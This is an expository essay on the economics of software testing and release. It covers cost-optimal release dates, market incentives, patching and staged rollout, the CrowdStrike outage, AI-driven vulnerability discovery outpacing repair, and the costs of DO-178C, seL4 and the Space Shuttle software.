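Using an average cost per fault can also hide the risk from a single severe fault. Suppose one of the 1,250 faults destroys customers' records and would cost 10,000 units if it escaped, while the others still cost one unit each. On day 161 there is a 4% chance that testers have missed it, so the expected loss from that fault alone is 400 units, nearly twice the earlier estimate for the whole release.

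If this fault is as easy to find as the others, the remedy is to test longer, and the cheapest release date moves to day 271. By then five or six faults are left, and there is a 0.4% chance that the expensive one is among them. Even a fault costing a million units would move the date only to day 495, because the chance of missing any given fault halves every 35 days.

The answer is very different if the fault is hard to find. Suppose testers would need 20,000 days, on average, to find it. A day of testing then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a loss of 10,000 units, so it saves half a unit on average. Since the day costs one unit, the fault justifies only a little extra testing. The cheapest release date is day 195, when there is still a 99% chance that the fault is in the program. If 1,000 customers then use the program much as the testers did, one of them will trigger the fault after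 about 20 days on average.

The formula correctly shows that more testing would be poor value here. But with an expected loss of 9,900 units, the company should look for some other protection, such as backing up the records or carefully reviewing the code that deletes them. The release-date models leave out those options and only compare release with one more day of testing, which is often the wrong comparison for rare, severe faults.

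A company may not know that a few of its faults are very expensive to repair after release. Suppose that one fault in 1,000 costs 10,000 units and the rest cost one each. The average is then about 11 units, and if all the faults are equally easy to find, the company should test until day 281. But if it estimates c from its last 300 late repairs, there is a 74% chance that none of them was expensive, in which case it will put c at one unit and release on day 161. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* describes the general pattern, in which each possible failure is unlikely but together they occur at a significant rate and with unpredictable severity.

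### What companies use

Some companies use reliability growth models when they decide on a release. *An Overview of Practical Software Reliability Prediction* (2017), from Nokia, reports that the company fitted such models to the faults found in important telecommunications products over several years, and used them to predict how many faults would remain at delivery and how many its customers would find. Rotella, Chulani and Goyal, of the network equipment maker Cisco, predicted how reliable a new version would be in use from the numbers of faults reported by testers, fixed by programmers and still unresolved.

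Such companies seem to be a minority. *Reliability Measurement* (Sheldon, Kavi and colleagues, 1992) described a large gap between theory and practice. *Quantification of software reliability* (Vallée, 2025) names AT&T, Lucent, IBM, Raytheon and NASA among the organisations that adopted these techniques, but says that industry in general has adopted them less widely than it should have. One practical obstacle is that test records can be a poor guide to failures in use. *Some Successful Approaches to Software Reliability Modeling in Industry* (2005) describes this problem at Lucent, where many projects tested in improvised conditions.

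The Nokia and Cisco models predict how many faults are left, which helps a manager judge whether a version is ready. Finding the release date with the lowest total cost also requires weighing the cost of delay against the cost of failures, and there is much less evidence that this step is used in practice. Nagaraju and Fiondella say that most of the published formulas for a release date are "either unused or untested".

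Many teams cannot choose when to stop testing, because their release date is fixed. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams of people and AI agents that release at fixed intervals. The team can reserve the end of each cycle for testing and repair, but any faults it has not repaired by the release date ship with the product, so the number of remaining faults varies. Dalal and Mallows instead fix the number of faults that it makes sense to leave and let the release date vary.

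Managers surely make this calculation informally more often than they use the formula. A manager who says another month of testing isn't worth it has compared the same costs without writing them down.

### Testing after release

The early models assume that testing ends on the day of release. Once companies could send out fixes over the internet, they had less reason to stop testing at release. *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age* (Roy and Bagchi, 2004) showed that the total cost is lowest when testing continues past the release date. After release, the company no longer loses income from delay, so a further day of testing costs only the testers' wages.

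Suppose wages make up 0.2 of the daily unit in the running example and lost income the other 0.8, and users find faults half as fast as testers do. By Roy and Bagchi's formula, a maker who bears all of c should release near day 113, with about 130 faults left, and keep testing until about day 199, when ten are left. In between, users find 40 faults and testers find 80. The total cost falls from 211 units to 180, mostly because the product earns money seven weeks sooner.

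Users get the product earlier, but they run into 50 faults either way: the 40 they find while testing continues and the ten left at the end. Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob (2012) found a better result for users in *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems*, a study of custom-built business software. In their model too, the company releases earlier and with more undetected faults, yet users suffer fewer failures. This is probably because the cost of delay in their model rises faster and faster. When the release is earlier, a day's delay still costs little, so the company saves money by leaving fewer faults for users to find.

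In *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time*, Saxena, Kumar and colleagues extend earlier models to include a warranty and a separate date for the first patch, a repair sent out after release. In their numerical example, the company releases after about 21 weeks, when testers have removed 405 of an estimated 571 faults. They assumed the cost figures, so the example illustrates the method but isn't evidence that leaving 166 faults is sensible.

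Gal-Or and colleagues study bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who privately report security faults. They treat severe faults separately from minor ones, because criminals and honest researchers race to find the severe ones. In their model, a bounty makes it more likely that an honest researcher gets there first, so waiting is worth less to the company and it releases earlier. They limit this conclusion to companies that can check reports and send out safe repairs quickly, and they recommend bounties as an addition to testing before release. AI tools may help programmers write repairs faster, but they can also produce so many reports that a company struggles to check them.

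All these models assume that repairs reach users promptly and at little cost. They also do not remove the externality. If the maker in the running example bears only a fifth of c and can keep testing after release, its cheapest release date is about day 33, when the program still has 650 faults, 250 of which users will run into.

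## Why markets reward early release and later repair

The release-date calculation takes the cost of a day's delay as given. In some software markets this cost is very high, because a company that arrives late may never win the customers. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used this to explain why so many companies sold insecure software when engineers already knew how to make it more secure.

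### The race for customers

Anderson starts with the cost of production. The first copy of a program may cost millions, but each further copy costs almost nothing. When several companies sell interchangeable products, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of one more copy. Anderson's later textbook chapter *Economics* (2020) uses encyclopedias as an example. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* used to cost $1,600 for 32 volumes, then Microsoft sold an encyclopedia on disc for $49.95, and now Wikipedia is free. A company that wants to recover its development costs therefore needs a way to keep customers from leaving for a cheaper rival.

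Some products become more useful as more people use them, which is called a network effect. When developers began to expect the PC to outsell the Macintosh, they wrote their programs for the PC first. The PC then had more programs, so more people bought it, and still more developers wrote for it. A modest early lead can grow this way until rivals have almost no market left.

Switching costs also reward early release. Suppose a firm pays $150 for each of its 100 employees to use Microsoft Office. A free alternative would save it $15,000, but it would have to convert its files and retrain its people. The firm will switch if that costs less than $15,000, and Microsoft can raise its price if it costs more. The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian concluded that a software company is worth the total switching costs of all its customers, so customers it wins early go on paying for years.

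In such a market, a delay may cost a company far more than the income from the weeks it misses. In the running example of a program with 1,250 faults, the first day of testing saves about 25 units. If a month's delay brought a 10% risk of losing a market worth 10,000 units, each day of testing would cost about 33 units on average, and the company should release at once. Anderson quotes what people called the Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He thought this approach perfectly rational in many markets with network effects, though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

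The race also affects what companies build. A new operating system needs outside developers to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson thought this explained why Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little security, and why application developers could easily bypass the controls in Windows NT. Such weaknesses are harder to fix in version 3 than ordinary bugs, because by then many programs depend on the lax rules.

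Anderson admitted that economists disputed parts of this account. Being first is not enough. By the later chapter's count, 40 to 50 start-ups were building social networks before Facebook pulled ahead, and once some users began to leave Myspace, others followed. The reward goes to the company that first attracts a critical mass of users and keeps them, which it can't do if the product hardly works. The argument is also much weaker for a payroll program or a radiotherapy machine, which doesn't become more useful to one customer when others buy it.

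### Buyers who can't see quality

Customers could slow this race by paying more for reliable products, but first they would have to recognise which products are reliable. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. A used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only lemons are for sale. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

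A buyer of software can compare prices and features before paying, but may need months of use to discover how often a program fails. A company that spends an extra half-year on testing will therefore struggle to charge for it, while a rival that spent the time on new features can advertise them. Free trials and a maker's reputation help somewhat, but they help least with rare failures and security flaws, which most customers won't encounter during a trial. Unlike the seller in the used-car example, who knows the car's faults, software makers often don't know how many faults their own products contain.

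The usual remedy is for an expert to evaluate the product, but it matters who hires the expert. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme, the government evaluated products it planned to use itself. A later European scheme had the vendor choose and pay the evaluator, and its international successor, the Common Criteria, kept that rule. This gave vendors a reason to choose the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. In principle a lax laboratory could lose its licence, but Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the Common Criteria and found none satisfactory. Disputed cases are a poor sample of all evaluations, though the incentive he describes applies to the others too.

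### The fixed cost of a patch

Delay can be very expensive, for the reasons Anderson gives, while repair after release can be very cheap. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) explain in *Sell First, Fix Later* that the cost of a patch is mostly fixed, because a company writes it once and can then send it to any number of customers for almost nothing. A $100,000 patch comes to $100 per customer with 1,000 customers, and 10 cents with a million. A carmaker, by contrast, pays $100 per car to replace a $100 part, however many cars it has sold.

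In the model in *Sell First, Fix Later*, a larger market leads a software company to release earlier, with more faults, and to patch more afterwards. For physical goods, market size does not affect quality. The paper's 2003 version adds that early release and investment in patching reinforce each other, since a company that invests more in patching can enter the market sooner.

In the running example, the cheapest release date without patching is day 161, when 50 faults are left. If the company pays for a team that can repair 80% of the remaining faults before customers run into them, the cheapest date moves to day 80. The program then has 250 faults, but customers still run into only 50 of them. Leaving aside the team's wages, the total cost falls by about 80 units. If both the cost of waiting and the harm from faults grow with the number of customers, this saving grows too, while the wages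 stay the same. A company with a million customers will therefore hire the team, but one with a few hundred may not.

However, Arora and colleagues' other main result is that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The reason is probably market size again. A monopolist sets a price that some people won't pay. In Anderson's textbook example, a landlord could let 1,000 flats at $1,000 a month but earns more by letting 800 at $1,400 and leaving the rest empty. A software company that does the same has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of patches, so it relies more on testing and releases later.

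When two firms compete, the one whose product customers value more always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers are better off overall because they can use it sooner and the company supports it better afterwards. An early release full of bugs is therefore not by itself evidence of market failure. Critics of such releases tend to count the failures and overlook what customers would lose by waiting months for the product.

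This is compatible with Anderson's argument because a company still racing to dominate a market has a strong reason to release early, while one that already dominates it can wait. A monopolist has a reason to wait only if faults reduce its sales or the price it can charge, or raise its support costs. If buyers can't see the faults, or if much of the damage falls on people who never bought the product, that reason weakens and the company may release too early. Which effect is larger will vary by product and can't be determined from the model alone.

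### Online services, error reports and bounties

Companies now run much of their software on their own servers and let customers use it over the internet. *Patching the Cloud* models the vendor of such a service and compares it with a traditional vendor, whose customers install the program themselves. The online vendor releases earlier, with more defects, and patches a smaller proportion of them, yet makes a larger profit. It does so despite bearing more of the cost of failures, which alone should lead it to test for longer. One plausible reason is that it can repair its own servers once, without waiting for thousands of customers to install a patch. In the model, the online vendor can also remove more defects than would be efficient for society, even though it leaves more than a traditional vendor does.

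Early customers also do some of the testing. August and Niculescu (2013) note that automatic error reports from users' machines make faults cheaper to find, another reason to release early. They quote Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who said in 2002 that such reports had helped the company remove more than half of all errors in Office XP with a single update. But the first buyers get a worse product, and at the 1968 conference Glennie had begged manufacturers to stop using customers as testers.

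Bug bounties pay outsiders to look for flaws. Using a model, Gal-Or and colleagues predict that a company with a bounty will release earlier. They also conclude that a company that admits researchers by invitation should invite fewer experts than there are criminals searching, roughly half as many when the numbers are large. Only the first expert to find a flaw gets paid, so each extra invitation lowers everyone's chance of being paid and they all search less hard. The model includes only the company's profit, so it leaves out what users lose while the company keeps a flaw secret.

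### Releasing in stages

A patch is itself a new release and may contain new faults. August, Dao and Kim mention Microsoft patches that crashed some users' machines with the "blue screen of death". They study a pricing scheme in which customers who keep the right to decide when to patch pay a different price from those who let the vendor patch automatically. Automatic patching closes security holes sooner, but it can also deliver a bad patch to everyone at once.

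Staged release limits that damage. The company first gives a new version to a small group, often its own staff or 1% of users, and watches for crashes, complaints and slow responses. Engineers call this group the canary. If nothing goes wrong for a few hours or days, the company releases the version to 10% of users and then to everyone. If something does go wrong, it rolls back, returning the affected users to the previous version.

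Staged release is good at catching common, immediate failures but poor at catching rare or delayed ones. By the rule of three, if a new version crashes one machine in 1,000, a first group, or canary, of 3,000 machines has a 95% chance of including at least one that crashes. If the version crashes every machine, a canary of one is enough. But a group of 3,000 will usually miss a fault that affects one machine in a million, and a group of any size running in March will miss a fault that occurs only on 29 February.

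Google's engineers popularised the error budget, a way of deciding how much of this risk to take. A team agrees how reliable its service should be, say 99.9% over a 30-day month. The remaining 0.1%, about 43 minutes of complete failure, is the budget. While some of it is left, the team may release new features as fast as it likes. Once the budget is used up, the team stops adding features and works on reliability until the service meets its target again. If a new version fails completely for an hour, releasing it to 1% of users uses the equivalent of 36 seconds of the budget, while releasing it to everyone uses 60 minutes, about 17 more than the month allows.

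An error budget makes sense when each minute of failure does about the same harm, as when a search page won't load. The failure is small, the company can see it on a chart, and the user tries again. Ten minutes of corrupted medical records would use up the same share of the budget as ten minutes of failed searches, though the harm might last for years. Rolling back to the old program doesn't restore records that the new one deleted, or retrieve data that a thief has copied. Some failures, such as a pension program slightly underpaying people, don't show up on any chart. For a machine that delivers radiation, even one failure among the first 1% of patients would be too many. Repair after release is a reasonable substitute for testing only if failures are small, visible and reversible, and if the repair arrives before they have done much harm.

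### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike had a staged release process but did not use it for everything it sent out. Its Falcon software monitors customers' computers for attacks. On Windows, part of Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash brings down the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the software were tested automatically and manually, then released to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

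CrowdStrike sent out a second kind of update, called Rapid Response Content, to keep up with new methods of attack. These files specified which patterns of behaviour the software should look for. The company regarded them as configuration data rather than code. It checked them with a program called the Content Validator but did not release them in stages, and customers could not hold them back.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of pattern, added in February 2024, that had 21 fields when the code that used it supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because every test put a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The automated tests consisted of 12 fixed cases with manually chosen data. The new type passed a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike then released four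 sets of patterns that used it, and all of them worked because they also had wildcards in the last field.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more files, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator approved that file because it was built on the assumption that the software would receive 21 values. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read beyond the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had relied on the test in March, the validator and the earlier successes, but none of those successes had exercised the faulty step.

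CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that by then it had sent more than 8 million Windows machines into a cycle of restarts. Withdrawing the file protected only machines that hadn't yet received it. Richardson, an executive at another security company, explains in *Key learnings from the days the digital world stood still* that people had to restart the others in a special mode with administrator rights. This was slow for large organisations with scattered equipment. If each of 8 million machines took 15 minutes, the repairs would take two million hours of labour, nearly all of it by customers' staff. About 99% of the machines were back online after ten days. Richardson cites an estimate of up to $5.4 billion in losses for the largest American firms.

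Even a tiny canary release would very probably have caught this fault, because an affected machine crashed the next time Windows reported a certain common kind of event. CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry such updates, since customers remain exposed to a new attack until they receive the pattern for it. But this file was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, and an hour's delay would have done customers little harm. The company seems to have set one release speed for a whole class of updates, based on the most urgent ones.

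Its remedies included checking the number of fields, testing each field with specific values, and letting customers choose when they receive updates. It also began to release these files in stages, first to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, pausing after each step to collect data. Most of this was already standard practice for its code.

### When finding outruns repair

The argument for later repair has so far assumed that faults come to light at a manageable rate. They used to, partly because many faults, like those in E. N. Adams's figures for IBM products, caused failures so rarely in ordinary use that a company could safely leave them alone. But if a rare input opens a security hole, an attacker who finds it can supply that input on purpose.

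In a 2001 example, Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, where a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any given one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which is ten times too high for these inputs.) Anderson also joked that the defender would send so many reports that Microsoft would have stopped reading them.

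AI has since made it much easier for both sides to search for bugs. If each could search 100 times as hard, the defender would find about 63% of the bugs in a year and the attacker would find about 100. But if the defender could still repair only 10,000 bugs a year, 99 of the attacker's 100 would remain usable.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in important software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026) reported that by late May the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic said at the time that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), it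 had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, which to its knowledge had patched 629. At the average pace since April, patching the remaining 4,458 would take about four years, even if no new reports arrived.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much harsher count. It reports that between early September and early November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes, for a total of 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which a project has published a repair, whether or not the project replied to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, which may account for some of its tone. Many of the reports were also quite recent,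 which partly explains the low share of repairs in November.

By both counts, most of the flaws remain unrepaired. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and they have to read every report, including the wrong ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says that Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. Of 34 published reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and have yet to assess nine. Checking reports before sending them takes longer but seems to help. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project verified each of its 120 findings before reporting it, and by its own account 80% now have repairs.

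A backlog of flaws does not necessarily lead to damage. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. That is reassuring so far, but attackers have had little time, and quiet attacks may go unnoticed.

Hurried repair can also cause problems. In mid-November 2026, technical failures hit American airlines, banks and technology companies, and on 17 November an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA). Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on patches for a flaw in the programming language PHP that researchers had discovered with AI the month before, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). He said that organisations were upgrading their systems and that some were "not coming back as expected". The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance.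 Clayton later told Congress that the outage came from "routine upgrades" and that nothing indicated a link between the failures, as Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* reported.

This was the only one of the outages that officials had publicly tied to AI, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and said AI was not involved, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Senator Mark Warner saw a broader pattern, and in Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* (2026) he describes enormous pressure on companies and agencies to patch immediately, "often all at once". His explanation is plausible. Cyprus Mail cites a Washington Sun report, based on three sources, that the NSA and Wall Street executives had privately told members of Congress that AI found the flaws they needed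 to fix. There is still little public evidence that patching caused the other outages.

Such pressure could cause outages without any attack. Suppose a rushed patch has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an outage that does 100 units of damage, and a day of testing would remove this risk. Testing then prevents an expected one unit of damage. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone breaks in during that day and does 5,000 units of damage, waiting adds an expected half a unit, so the organisation should test the patch first. If AI makes a break-in ten times as likely, waiting adds an expected five units, and the organisation should install the patch untested. If 1,000 organisations do this in the same week, about ten will have an outage.

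Later repair therefore costs more than Arora and colleagues' fixed cost suggests, at least for security flaws. The vendor still pays once to write a patch, but each customer has to test it on its own systems, restart them and accept some risk of failure. If 10,000 organisations each spend two hours on every patch, each patch takes 20,000 hours of their time. Those hours grow with the number of customers and don't appear in the vendor's accounts. The total is largest for older software, because AI is now finding flaws that companies left in it over several decades, when they had good reason to expect that nobody would find them.

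Testers can also use the same tools on new software before release. If AI doubled the rate at which testers find faults in the running example, the cheapest release date would move from day 161 to day 98, and the program would ship with 25 faults instead of 50. That assumes programmers can repair faults as quickly as testers find them, including about 50 on the first day.

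## What design assurance costs and who buys it

Companies that can repair a product cheaply after release have good reason to test it less beforehand. A few buyers, including aircraft makers, NASA and processor makers, still pay for much more assurance. They pay mostly for the labour of design assurance, from writing detailed requirements to proving that code is correct. Aviation has the most explicit scale for deciding how much of this work a program needs.

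### The levels of DO-178C

Developers of aircraft software normally follow the DO-178C standard to satisfy an aviation authority. Before they apply it, a safety assessment of the whole system assigns each program a level. Rapita Systems explains that the level depends on what would happen if the program failed. Verifysoft's *DO-178C Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* lists five levels, from A for catastrophic consequences to E for none. Developers must produce evidence that they have met every objective for the program's level.

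| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | None | 0 | None |
| D | Minor | 26 | Plans, written requirements, a test of every high-level requirement |
| C | Major | 62 | Tests of detailed requirements, tests that run every statement in the code |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Tests that make every decision in the code come out both ways, more independent review |
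| A | Catastrophic | 71 | A stricter coverage test, a check on any instructions the compiler has added |

The step from Level D to Level C is by far the largest. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B, but it requires someone other than the author to check the work for 30 objectives, compared with 18 at Level B.

The stricter coverage test is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false question, such as whether a year is divisible by four, and a decision combines one or more conditions to choose what the program does next. Under the definition in Dupuy and Leveson (2000), *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tests must make every decision and every condition both true and false. They must also show that each condition can change the decision while the others stay the same.

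A correct calendar program has a decision with three conditions. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4 and not divisible by 100, or if it is divisible by 400. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Year | Divisible by 4 | Not divisible by 100 | Divisible by 400 | Leap year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2100 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2000 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

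Each row differs from the one above it in a single condition, and the answer changes every time. The first two years alone would satisfy Level B, since they produce both outcomes of the decision. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes up to 2^n. For ten conditions, the minimum for MC/DC is 11 tests, compared with up to 1,024 for every combination.

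MC/DC measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code as written, so it can miss a condition that the programmer left out. For example, a calendar program that wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year has only one condition, so testing 2023 and 2024 achieves full MC/DC without revealing the fault. To guard against this, the standard requires developers to derive their tests from the requirements and use coverage to find code that those tests missed. If the requirements include the rule about century years, the tests should include 2100, which is not a leap year.

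### What the levels cost

Little good evidence exists on how much each level adds to the cost. The most specific figures come from *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* by Hilderman, a consultant who trains companies to use the standard. He puts Level D at 15% more than consumer or financial software of medium quality, and Level C at 35% more than Level D. He calls the difference in software cost between Levels B and A quite minor. The figures for Levels D and C would together make Level C about 55% more expensive than the consumer or financial software, yet on the same page he says that the standard raises initial engineering costs by 25–40%. Hilderman says the figures draw on dozens of reviews of companies' processes, but he doesn't give the data, and he has a commercial interest in making the standard look affordable.

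He offers a plausible reason why Level B costs little more than Level C. Level C already requires testing against the detailed requirements, and those tests usually cover 80–90% of the branches in the code.

Companies have complained most about MC/DC. Jackson called it extremely costly and said studies had yet to establish its benefits. Dupuy and Leveson tried it on about 6,000 lines of code that controlled a scientific satellite's orientation. They first tested the program against its specification, then used tools to find what those tests had missed and wrote more tests to fill the gaps. The second step took about 40% of the total testing time, making testing about two thirds longer.

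The extra work found faults that mattered. Programmers had changed how the software recorded whether the satellite's solar paddles were open, but had not updated all the code that used that record, so when the paddles were open the program used the wrong figures for how the satellite's mass was distributed. The effect was too small to notice in the earlier simulations.

However, a less strict coverage test would have found that fault too. The one fault that Dupuy and Leveson describe as needing full MC/DC would have done no damage. MC/DC also cost little more than the weaker test, probably because only 11% of the program's decisions had more than one condition. The study is therefore good evidence for measuring coverage but weaker evidence for using MC/DC, and it examined only one program.

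Cost data were still scarce sixteen years later. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, reports that avionics companies guard their cost data as corporate secrets. Even the share of the budget spent on writing code is uncertain. Some industry estimates put it at 20–25%, but Heimdahl and colleagues thought it was closer to 5%. They concluded that software built to DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, was relatively free of faults but quite expensive, and they found no alternative good enough to replace it.

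### The price of a proof

The cost of proof is better documented because the seL4 research project published how much effort its proof took. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its code meets its specification, and a computer checked every step.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took 20.5. About nine of the proof's person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, so the paper estimates that a second kernel of this kind would take eight person-years in all. The table compares these figures with a standard formula's estimate for an ordinary kernel. The $64 figure is calculated from the project's own labour costs.

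| Kernel | Person-years | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel of the same size, no proof (estimate) | 4 | $64 |
| Second kernel with a proof (estimate) | 8 | $127 |
| seL4 as built | 22.7 | $362 |

By this estimate, seL4 cost almost six times as much as ordinary code. A comparison with a real kernel is kinder to it. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) says that Pistachio, an earlier kernel built in similar circumstances with no claim of assurance, was only two to three times cheaper. Klein and colleagues also cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, which demands less than their proof provides. (Their 2009 paper gave this as $10,000, which they later called an embarrassing typo.)

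Before the team began the main work of checking the C code against a detailed design, student projects and other use had uncovered 16 faults in the code. The proof uncovered another 144 that testing had missed. Many were simple slips, such as typing mistakes, but they could often have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The work continues after the proof is complete, because each change to the code can break the proof. Small optimisations that took about a day to write took two or three days to verify, and a redesign of the scheduler needed nine person-months of proof work. A company that changes its product every week would struggle to keep its proof up to date.

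The main proof shows that the C code behaves exactly as specified for every possible input. On some processors, further proofs extend this to the machine code and show that one program can't read or change another's data without permission. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind these proofs. The hardware must work as described, and so must about 340 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Devices that write to memory directly must not overwrite the kernel. The secrecy proof doesn't cover timing, so the time an operation takes might still reveal information to a program.

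The faults have been in these assumptions. The seL4 project has reported no case of verified code departing from its specification in more than 15 years. Over the same period, small faults turned up in every kind of code that the proof leaves out. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every change, some to cover the unproved parts and others to check that the specification describes what they want.

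### The Space Shuttle's software

The verified part of seL4 is only about 10,000 lines long. The Space Shuttle's flight software had 420,000 lines, and its developers made it reliable without proving it correct. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) describes the 260 people who maintained it. Their last 11 versions had a total of 17 known errors, while Fishman would expect about 5,000 in a commercial program of similar complexity.

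About a third of the work took place before anyone wrote code. The specification ran to 40,000 pages. To let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, the group changed 6,366 lines of code, and the specification for that change took 2,500 pages, about one for every two and a half lines. A separate team of testers, with its own manager, competed with the programmers to find faults. The programmers responded by inspecting their code more carefully, and the group found 85% of its errors before formal testing began.

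When someone found an error, the group also looked for what had let it through and for similar mistakes elsewhere. A rounding error once stopped the Shuttle's robotic arm during crew training. The programmers found eight other places in the code with the same type of calculation. Seven were harmless, but the eighth could have cut off communication with the ground at a critical moment.

Fishman called the Shuttle software "bug-free", but his own figures contradict this. *Sasquatch, El Dorado and Bug-free Software* (2014) sets his article beside an essay by Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, who thought that a mythology had grown up around the software. She still admired it, and in a piece for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) she cited its extraordinarily low rate of errors in flight as evidence that most software does not have to be unreliable for technical reasons.

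It was expensive, though the cost per line depends on which lines are counted. C2 Wiki's *They Write The Right Stuff*, a short summary of Fishman's article, gives the group's annual budget as $35 million. That is $83 a year for each line of flight software, or $1,250 a line over 15 years at a constant budget. But the flight software also needed a great deal of supporting code on the ground. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) puts the total at about 2 million lines, which lowers the 15-year figure to about $260 a line. These are rough sums, and they include years of changes and maintenance that the seL4 figure leaves out.

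### Evidence about the product

The Shuttle group credited its process for its results, and DO-178C also relies heavily on process. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but argued that the link is too weak to show that a particular system is dependable. A factory that makes thousands of identical parts can judge its process by sampling them, but software developers rarely make the same thing twice.

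The committee wanted developers to build dependability cases like those Jackson later argued for, with explicit claims backed by evidence. It also wanted them to state how confident they are in each claim and what they assume about the system's surroundings. An outsider should be able to check a case for no more than a tenth of what it cost to assemble. Developers with enough expertise could choose their own methods. The committee accepted that some systems might be impossible to build to the required standard at an acceptable price.

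Heimdahl and colleagues were scathing about these recommendations. They said the committee considered only testing and formal methods and left out structured code reviews, which had much better evidence behind them. They also found no data to support the committee's belief that formal methods would save money. In experiments by Leveson and her students, even trained graduate students made more mistakes with formal specifications than with less formal ones. Engineers need to be able to read a specification to tell whether it describes the right system.

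But both sides agreed that the industry needed more data about software failures and which methods prevent them. Jackson contrasts this lack of data with road safety, where American researchers can link car designs to records of about 40,000 deaths a year. No government agency had the job of even recording fatal accidents involving software. A manager therefore has very little evidence for estimating how many failures an extra million dollars of review would prevent, and can much more easily see what a failure has already cost.

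### The Pentium division fault

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. The chip calculated quotients using a built-in table, and five of the table's 1,066 entries were missing. Intel calculated that the fault would affect one in 9 billion random divisions, or a typical spreadsheet user once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated that some users would encounter it once every 24 days, and stopped shipping computers that contained the chip.

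Random testing was a poor way to find this fault. By the rule of three, testers would have needed 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing it, which would take about ten months in a simulator running 1,000 divisions a second. Checking the table itself would have meant comparing 1,066 entries with the mathematics.

At first Intel offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed accurate division. After a public outcry, it agreed to replace any affected chip on request and set aside $475 million to cover the cost. Ignoring inflation, that would have paid for about 150 projects the size of seL4.

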